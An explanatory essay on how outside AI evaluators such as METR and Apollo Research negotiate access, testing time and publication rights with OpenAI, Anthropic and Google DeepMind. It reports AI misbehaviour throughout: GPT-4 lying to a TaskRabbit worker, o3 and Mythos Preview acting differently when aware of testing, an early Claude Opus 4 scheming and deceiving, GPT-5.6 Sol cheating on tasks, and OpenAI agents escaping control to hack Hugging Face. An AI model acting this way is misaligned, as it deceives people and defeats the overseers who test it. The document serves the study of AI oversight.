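# How outside AI evaluators negotiate access and independence with frontier labs

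## The evaluators, the labs and the first agreements, 2023 to 2024

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its safety practices. Since 2023 a handful of such groups, chiefly the American non-profit METR and the London-based Apollo Research, have tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the "frontier labs" that train the most capable AI systems. They test whether a model has abilities that could do serious harm, such as keeping itself running on rented servers or deceiving the people supervising it. When this work began, no law required the labs to give evaluators access, so each evaluator had to agree with the company it was testing on what it could see and publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as still dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to sending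 a model prompts and reading its replies.

Companies had reasons to agree anyway. Testing for unfamiliar dangers takes skills that a lab's staff may lack, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this as a reason for recruiting more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI had also said in February 2023 that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. And the public has more reason to trust a clean result from an outsider than one from the developer, at least if the outsider is free to publish a bad one. A lab had to weigh these benefits against the risk of leaks about unreleased products, the chance of an embarrassing finding, and the time its engineers would spend.

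### ARC Evals, METR and Apollo Research

METR began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley. Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 after leading the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, joined ARC and started working out what a careful lab ought to test for. That work grew into a team called ARC Evals. On its 2023 homepage, ARC Evals said Barnes ran the project, with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as advisers. It described itself as largely separate from ARC's other research.

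Beth Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting the progress of deep learning, according to her METR profile, and then at OpenAI, where her work included checking code-writing models for misalignment before release. Such ties raise questions of independence that come up later, but in 2023 they also meant that the evaluator understood how a lab worked. ARC Evals announced that it was leaving ARC to become a standalone non-profit, and in December 2023 it did so under the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Barnes is its chief executive. Its president, Chris Painter, leads its dealings with governments and labs, according to his METR profile.

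Apollo Research's team is about a year younger than METR's. Its *18-month update* (December 2024) puts its start in mid-2023. Marius Hobbhahn is its chief executive. Apollo has a narrower speciality than METR, scheming, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Unlike METR, it sells some of its work to labs and governments.

### GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

ARC Evals' first major evaluation was of GPT-4, and it was a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its public release. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. It invited ARC to take part in "red teaming", in which testers look for flaws as an attacker would. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also gave the team early access.

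The team wanted to know whether a model could replicate autonomously, which meant getting money, using it to rent computing power, installing copies of itself there and carrying on when something went wrong. Barnes and her colleagues broke that down into smaller tasks for the model, such as setting up an open-source language model on a new server or carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person.

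OpenAI described the terms in GPT-4's system card, the document in which a company reports on a model's testing and safety at release. It had given ARC several early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. The choice of checkpoint matters because a model's abilities change as training continues. ARC did not get the version that OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples of the tasks being tested. OpenAI said the final version had improved in ways relevant to the test, with better problem-solving and a longer context (the amount of text a model can work with at once).

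The lack of fine-tuning was probably the more serious gap. A model that fails a task may be incapable of it, or may only need better instructions, a tool it lacks or some practice. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and without it a failed test is weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, Barnes explained how her team improvised. The model had no good way to browse the web, so a person clicked where it told them to. Sometimes a person chose the most promising of several next steps the model had produced, or corrected an invented fact to see whether the model would succeed without that one flaw. Barnes called some of these measures hacks, which the team needed because it could not fine-tune the model. METR (2024) later turned the approach into guidelines, which advise evaluators to do some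 basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures, and treat those that more work would easily fix differently from the rest.

In the best-known episode from the tests, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning before acting, and in this chain of thought it wrote that it should not reveal what it was. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The chain of thought showed the testers that the model had made this false statement to hide what it was, which they could not have learned from the reply alone.

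ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating autonomously. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge that version. Neither had happened when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

Later that year the team tested the released model in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They built four agents by connecting models to software that carried out the models' chosen actions on a computer. Two of the agents used the released GPT-4, one used a pre-release version and one used Claude 1.3. All four could manage only the easiest of twelve tasks. But the released GPT-4 completed a few that the pre-release version could not, so the model ARC Evals had been allowed to test before launch was weaker than the one the public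 received. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the pre-release agent also had a shorter context. This hardly matters for judging the terms of access, because a longer context was one of the improvements OpenAI had listed for the final version, and ARC had no chance to test it.

The versions of GPT-4 and Claude that the team used had also been trained to refuse unethical requests, which made it harder to measure what they could do. When an agent refused, a team member rewrote the refusal as a plan to proceed, then let the model continue. In one phishing run, this happened ten times, or in about 6% of the agent's actions. A lab could have made these edits unnecessary by supplying a version without the refusal training.

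Neither Christiano nor Barnes made large claims for the exercise. Christiano wrote in an online discussion of the GPT-4 tests that they did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and that fine-tuning might be the most important missing piece. He thought they were best viewed as practice in building institutions that could one day inform real decisions. The finding has held up fairly well. Barnes told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (July 2024), that her team had forecast how soon the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought impossible, and that the surprises were at the low end of what they expected. A weak test can still give the right answer when a model is far from dangerous, but it would be much less reassuring about a model that is close to dangerous.

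### Collaboration, evaluation or audit

Many readers mistook the GPT-4 exercise for an audit, a word that implies a kind of protection. In a research collaboration, a lab gives outside researchers access to a model and both sides learn about testing, but neither has a duty to report to the public. An evaluation measures a particular model well enough to support a claim about it, for instance that the version on sale cannot replicate by itself. An audit checks whether a stated standard has been met, and the auditor has a right to the evidence it needs and a duty to report the result.

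In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, published by the end of May 2024, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what an evaluator may disclose, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release.

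There was also no published standard, and Barnes was still drafting one in mid-2023. The threshold she had in mind was whether a model could plausibly replicate by itself if no human tried to stop it, and any model more capable than GPT-4 would need careful checks against it. She wanted labs to pass an evaluation before training a much larger model as well as before releasing one, since use inside the company could be almost as risky as public use. The auditor would receive the base model and a set budget for enhancing it. ARC Evals had no such arrangement for GPT-4.

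Barnes told Filan that she was puzzled by how much confusion there had been. Her reaction was reasonable, since the limits were in the GPT-4 system card from the first day and ARC Evals stated on its homepage that it had not yet completed an authoritative evaluation of any model. But on the same page it said it partnered with Anthropic and OpenAI "to evaluate their AI systems" and raised the possibility of certifying companies in future. A casual reader could easily have concluded that someone was overseeing the labs. Barnes said bluntly that her organisation had no power to tell labs what to do, and that when it worked under an NDA it could only ask afterwards for permission to publish.

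### A year with little access

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer who tracks the labs' safety practices, criticized the companies for giving outside evaluators too little access. He said METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, though many people concerned with AI safety believed it had continuing relationships with the labs and saw their models before release. Other evaluators also had little access, he said. The only recent case he could find was that Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, and he thought this access was too shallow because the testers could not fine-tune the models.

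His argument depended on distinguishing external evaluation from red teaming, which the labs did a lot of. He estimated that a red-teaming exercise might involve several subject experts probing a model for about ten hours each, whereas an evaluation team brings tests it has spent roughly 10,000 hours developing. He also argued that evaluators need somewhat deeper access than customers will get. If a team cannot draw out a dangerous ability even with the filters switched off and the refusal training removed, that is decent evidence that customers will not either.

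He had to amend one part of his account because Google DeepMind had reported giving outside groups more access than he had first credited. The groups had several weeks with a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and could turn the safety filters down or off, according to the company. But it did not name them, which makes their independence hard to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* still found this practice in 2026.

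Unwilling labs and a shortage of competent evaluators could each help explain why outside access was limited. METR conceded that it was short of staff and could not promise every leading lab a thorough evaluation at short notice. But it called the labs' willingness to share access and information the bigger bottleneck, and pointed to help that would have required little labour from it, such as commenting on a lab's evaluation plan or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. METR had an interest in making this argument, but a shortage of evaluators cannot explain why labs were slow to accept help that required so little of them. One participant in the debate reported a lab employee's opinion that outsiders were very slow and that the labs were far better at eliciting what their own models could do. That may well have been true in 2024, but it does not settle whose results should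 be believed.

Anthropic's explanation was practical. It had said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support from its own staff, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Outside tests could be awkward to run. Anthropic has said that just installing BIG-bench, a public collection of 204 tests from more than 450 contributors, on its systems took significant engineering effort.

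Someone who had worked on METR's side gave a more specific account of the trouble with Claude. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that served its models while METR needed a model that stayed available and answered quickly, and keeping it running with proper access controls was painful. Both organisations were growing fast and kept changing their points of contact. But this person thought that once the arrangements existed, granting access was as simple as pressing a button, and proposed that if at least ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to as well. On this account, the burden was real but came mostly from setting up, which explains the difficult first collaboration better than the long gap that followed.

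### Lab-supported testing returns

METR lists reports on GPT-4o in August 2024, o1-preview in September and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, all marked as partnerships with the developer. Partnership did not always mean testing before release. GPT-4o had been on the market since May and that version of Claude since June. Only the o1-preview report is dated the day the model launched.

Labs were also borrowing the evaluators' methods. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes results from machine-learning tasks that OpenAI took from METR and ran itself. This suited METR's stated aim of designing tests that anyone could use, but a test that a developer runs on its own model is not a third-party evaluation.

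Governments had meanwhile set up their own evaluators. The American and British AI Safety Institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). METR's report later that month covered the older model of the same name.

Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a long chain of thought before it answers, ahead of its public release in December 2024. Apollo published a paper alongside OpenAI's system card, with fuller explanations and additional results. It had concluded that several leading models were capable of scheming, and it recommended that developers monitor the chains of thought of their most capable models for signs of it. Apollo described its pre-deployment tests as a way to inform the companies' deployment strategy, but it did not claim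 any power to hold back a release. METR had said that informing deployment strategy was never formally part of the 2023 pilots.

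## Access: how long, how deep and at what stage

A lab can give an evaluator its newest model but only a few days to test it, or plenty of time but no information about how the model was trained. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three aspects of access: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the lab discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. Evaluators also negotiate whom they may talk to inside the lab and how early in a model's development they can start, and the arguments of late 2026 were largely about those two points.

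### Black, grey and white boxes

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its responses. The company may also provide other things, such as the raw chain of thought, earlier checkpoints, or a "helpful-only" version that lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on its own data and see some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of the model's internal calculations. On this scale, ARC Evals had black-box access to GPT-4 in 2023, since it could not fine-tune the model.

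Deeper access can help an evaluator learn more in the same amount of time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts. A tester who can only read replies may need tens of thousands of them to notice, while one who can see the model's output probabilities might estimate the risk from far fewer. But deeper access is riskier for the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone could use the same probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, which labs keep secret, and that an evaluator who works with several labs might carry know-how from one to another.

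They wrote their taxonomy partly to fill a gap in European rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It says this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but not what any of those phrases would require. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

- **Access Level 1 ("best practice")** is black-box access with minimal information, such as the model's standing instructions and yes-or-no answers about the company's own test results.
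- **Access Level 2 ("the state of the art")** is grey-box access with more detail, for instance on how the company ran its tests.
- **Access Level 3 ("more innovative")** is white-box access with the company's full internal test reports.

This is a proposal by researchers, not a ruling by regulators, and it oddly makes "best practice" the weakest of the three. Charnock and colleagues would use it for minor updates and low-risk models. A company that wanted to limit access could still cite the phrase and offer little more than prompts and replies.

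### What an evaluator can do in a week

The Code is firmer about time, treating 20 business days, or four working weeks, as the minimum for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They add that Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

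A team can run its existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. It usually does not have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the new model, build the software that lets the model act on a computer, or repeat a test that went wrong.

A low score is hard to interpret because a failure without good elicitation is weak evidence that a model cannot do the task. OpenAI has written that the software around a model, which it calls the harness, can change how well the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Evaluators need time to build and debug a harness for a new model. A low score after a week therefore shows only the minimum the model can do, and the evaluator cannot tell how much more it is capable of.

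The argument is sound, but it doesn't settle how much time evaluators need. More testing can reveal capabilities that earlier tests missed, but it can't prove the limit of what a model can do. A week may be enough for a model as far from dangerous as GPT-4 was, but not for one close to a threshold, where slightly better elicitation could change the conclusion. Longer access can also help the company, because evaluators who have time to recheck their work are less likely to overstate a danger.

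A longer testing window takes more of the company's staff time to supervise and can delay a release. The model may also change so much over four weeks that evaluators test something different from what the public gets, as happened with GPT-4. A lab could reduce this problem by letting evaluators start on an early checkpoint and rerun the most important tests on the final version. OpenAI supplied early checkpoints of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

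The labs also run their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, argues that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems best. In 2025, for example, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, might become if a malicious user fine-tuned them. Few groups outside the big labs have the infrastructure for such an experiment, so OpenAI ran it itself, asked outsiders to review the method and results over several weeks, and changed the process in response to their comments.

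That seems a sensible use of scarce outside expertise. But the company chooses the experiment that outsiders review, and its own tests cannot reassure people who distrust it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that Apollo, METR and the US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

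### Models that recognise a test

Models have begun to notice when someone is testing them, which gives evaluators a further reason to want deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes this case. A model that can both deceive people and recognise a test might behave well until its release and worse afterwards.

Apollo and OpenAI found evidence that the model o3 acts covertly less often when its chain of thought mentions being tested. When they removed these mentions, the rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted them, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with standard black-box access could not have run this experiment because they cannot edit the model's reasoning.

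Even with the full chain of thought, outside evaluators can see that a model suspects it is being tested only if the model writes that down. When Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words.

Apollo therefore asks for the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with less safety training, and a view of the model's internal activity. It also proposes a parity rule, under which outside testers should get access equivalent to what the company's own testers used unless the company can show that they don't need it. The rule is attractive because nobody has to agree on what "appropriate" means and the company has already built the tools. Apollo stands to gain, since deeper access would make its services more valuable, but the o3 and Mythos results are good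 evidence for its position.

OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was less generous. By default it gave assessors models intended for the public or ready for use in products, and it gave deeper access when an evaluation required it. For GPT-5, some groups could read the chain of thought, and groups testing for cyber and biological dangers could use the model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI said such access required strict security.

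Labs' worry about security has some basis. METR, formerly ARC Evals, disclosed in August 2026 that it had suffered two notable security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key to AI models. The key only worked for publicly available models, which limited the damage, but a future thief might gain access to an unreleased one. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of the risk by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what evaluators do, or having them work on site.

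Access to a developer's information can matter as much as access to its model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. This let METR examine the company's reasoning, which it could not have learned by prompting the models. But the reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and they thought the process would not hold up if a developer tried to game it.

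The depth of access Google DeepMind gives outside groups has varied by model. It gave them Gemini 1.0 Ultra with safety filters on and did not let them fine-tune it, then loosened the terms for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its 2024 policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, committed it only to exploring how to involve independent third parties.

### Why the final checkpoint is too late

Even with longer and deeper access, evaluators might arrive too late. A lab's own staff use a model for weeks or months before the public does, and testing the final checkpoint just before release cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Barnes made a version of this point in 2023, when she wanted evaluations before large training runs, and METR developed it in January 2025.

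Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds two reasons. Much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how it responds to a warning, and evaluators can't learn about these from the model alone. Any single round of testing is also less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested.

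In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the company's control and hacked into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that this and other recent hacks were accidents during the testing of experimental models (*OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks*, 2026).

Apollo is right that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught this, but an evaluator inside the company might also have missed it. Chen blamed flawed testing procedures, so an outsider would have needed to examine both how OpenAI ran its tests and what the models did in them. The incident supports broad access as well as early access.

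How early and how often outsiders should test models remains unsettled. UK AISI suggests testing whenever risk may have risen meaningfully, for instance when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, or when a company gives a released model new tools. Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training runs themselves. It concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider could, but argues that few developers need expertise in AI scheming to sell a product, so a specialist group could build that expertise and use it across several companies. Apollo adds that this only works if such reviews become normal practice, since one cooperative lab would not be enough.

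### The September 2026 pledges

The Hugging Face incident brought the labs much closer to the evaluators' position, at least in public. Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months and can use its internal systems. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed Anthropic's wider call to pace AI development, but that commits his company to less than a signed agreement with a named evaluator would.

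In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if the companies ignored their findings. Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published its own principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted outsiders to check its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity. These would cover training, evaluation, internal use and release, so on paper outsiders could examine every stage. But OpenAI expected several assessors to take different parts according to their expertise, an early sign that it had in mind specialist assignments rather than an employee-like role.

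Later that month, President Trump and technology executives agreed on the White House accord, a framework that asks AI companies to adopt controls, audits and board oversight. According to *OpenAI Defends Safety Record Amid Hack Fallout as Trump Touts AI Self-Regulation* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court, and Elon Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework". The accord gave outside evaluators no legal way to insist on access.

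Some outside evaluations covered more than the finished model. In November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the labs were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. METR could have learned little about that from a week's access to a model about to be released.

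### OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the arrangement a pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily and chosen credible partners, but thought the pilot plainly fell short of Altman's pledge.

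Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample checkpoints and read records of the run, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role closer to a contractor's.

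Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce staff will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. They get access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. If they disagree, they can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They can also approach the committee directly. Transluce states that this access is not comparable to employee-like access, though it expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

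The documented access windows show that the pilot clearly improved the length of access. The Code's minimum of 20 business days falls roughly in the middle of those windows.

| Evaluator | What it tested or will test | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups Google did not name | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | Several weeks | Google DeepMind |
| Outside evaluators | Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | About a week | Charnock and colleagues |
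| Apollo and UK AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests, from December 2026 | Six weeks, planned | Transluce |
| Apollo | Subversion by OpenAI's models, 2026 pilot | Four months, planned | Apollo Research |

Access to people is much more limited. OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

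OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A gradual start is reasonable when a company is giving outsiders access to its most sensitive systems. But an evaluator who can speak only to approved people is unlikely to hear about a problem that the company has not noticed or would rather not disclose.

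Formal permission may not be enough, either. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts as they had before. They are not neutral about OpenAI, but if they are right, some employees on the approved list may tell evaluators less than they know.

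### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo complained publicly less than three weeks into the pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Chen called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking.

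Apollo had agreed to assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Evidence from one part of one training run could bear on the first claim for one model, but it could not show what other models had done while OpenAI's staff were using them.

Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo. It said the access offered was insufficient to assess Apollo's claims and less than OpenAI had announced in November, which was already less than Altman had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said even the agreed terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

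Chen's word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to widen access later, and its announcement had described two stages of work for Apollo. But in the reply as Faisal quotes it, Chen does not say what the correct scope is. The two sides were still negotiating on 5 December, with four months set aside for the whole pilot.

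## Publication: who decides what the public learns

The public learned of the dispute over Apollo's scope from Apollo, because its agreement with OpenAI lets it describe the conditions of its work. Not every evaluator has had that freedom. An evaluator's right to publish includes at least four separate permissions: to publish something about its work, to do so without the company's approval, to print the evidence behind its conclusions, and to tell readers what it had to leave out. An evaluator can have some of these without the others. For example, a company might let an evaluator announce that a model passed its tests but refuse to let it publish the results.

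### Approval under an NDA

In its 2023 pilots, METR had no right to publish and could only ask. By August 2025 it was publishing detailed reports on new OpenAI models, but it needed permission to publish the one on GPT-5. In a note on independence at the start of that report, METR explained that it had worked under a standard NDA, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post because the company had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

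Three months later, OpenAI described review and approval as its general practice and published extracts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one extract, an evaluator may use its results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, and anything the evaluator discovered by using that version. So even after the finished model went on sale, an evaluator that had tested an early checkpoint would still need permission to publish its findings, because the checkpoint would remain unreleased.

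Another extract also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to. A third is looser, with confidentiality that lapses after two years except for trade secrets, and it lets researchers publish non-commercial results from a publicly available model without approval.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review. Both purposes are reasonable, and an evaluator can misunderstand a system after only a week with it. But reviewing for accuracy gives a company more room to dispute a report than reviewing for confidential information does.

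METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) carried a similar note, this time with a long footnote. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was about confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could publish anything based only on information that was now public, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

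This legal right mattered because METR's own measurements were inconclusive. METR had tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It was also somewhat reassured about OpenAI's monitoring by internal incidents the company had told it about. If any of this information was not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the conclusions that relied on it.

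METR's statement that it made no important changes is good evidence that OpenAI used its power lightly. But the statement appeared in a post that needed OpenAI's approval, where it would have been awkward for METR to complain about OpenAI's edits. METR still supported the arrangement because it thought that developers should be able to share technical details without the evaluator passing them on, and that both sides could learn how to run outside evaluations before taking on the friction of formal oversight.

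### When the company reports the finding

Sometimes the company publishes an evaluator's finding itself. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model, internally or externally, after finding that it schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which the company said it had since reduced.

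Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such an unwelcome recommendation. The disclosure also shows that an evaluator's harshest advice can reach the public without a separate report. But a company that reports someone else's finding usually controls the wording, the timing and the accompanying explanation. If Anthropic had left the advice out, outsiders might never have known that Apollo gave it.

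Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its contributions to companies' system cards, including the one for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, for which Apollo compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints. Readers can use the page to see which system cards drew on Apollo's tests, but not to learn what a company chose not to publish.

### Evidence the company must release

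For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR gave private reports to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. This let METR use information that the companies probably would not have shared for immediate publication.

Four companies each decided separately what readers could see, so a company that approved a lot of evidence, including evidence of its own mistakes, might look worse than one that approved very little. Common rules would make candour less of a disadvantage. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), attributes differences in disclosure partly to evaluators' differing positions and interests, and proposes reporting principles for all evaluators so that readers can interpret and compare results consistently. These principles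 would help most if companies also agreed to release the same kinds of evidence.

Some of the limits on what METR says publicly come from its own policy. As of February 2026, METR sorted information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model could know about it, and they referred to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knew which model they meant. Staff were to use only public information when commenting on AI companies. For example, they could compare two models' published results, but outside official communications they were to avoid blanket statements, such as saying that no lab was close to a particular ability.

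METR warned its staff against confirming that they did *not* have access to something, because a listener might work out by elimination what they did have. This caution is sensible for an organisation holding several rivals' secrets, and the labs would probably share less without it. But it makes it harder for outsiders to find out which labs are giving access, as Stein-Perlman tried to do in 2024. It also means that the people who know most about an unreleased model cannot use what they know to correct a misleading claim about it.

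METR's November assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic affected public debate even though METR had no power over the company's decisions. METR has proposed that developers work with it to produce and share evidence about what can be learned about their models from incidents of misbehaviour, whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm, and how far automation is speeding up progress. This evidence would inform people outside the company only if the company let METR publish a good deal about its internal operations.

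### The terms of OpenAI's November pilot

The agreements for OpenAI's embedded pilot cover publication in more detail. Transluce has editorial control over its report, including its conclusions, but OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can appeal a redaction in the same way as a refusal of access. It can also tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it plans to list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

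OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, but the public will not. At a minimum, Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, and it will have access to at least one of these. This restriction is serious because a model can do harm before its release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model, the committee would learn of it, but the public would have to wait, perhaps indefinitely.

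Apollo plans two reports, one on whether training encourages models to subvert their controls and one on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect the behaviour. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

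The ban on removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable is valuable but will be hard to enforce. An unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will nearly always contain something confidential, so OpenAI could have a good reason for a redaction that also benefits the company.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing a claim on an OpenAI employee's word alone. Apollo needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI that the claim is true or some independent way to establish it. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo could confirm this from the system's own records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

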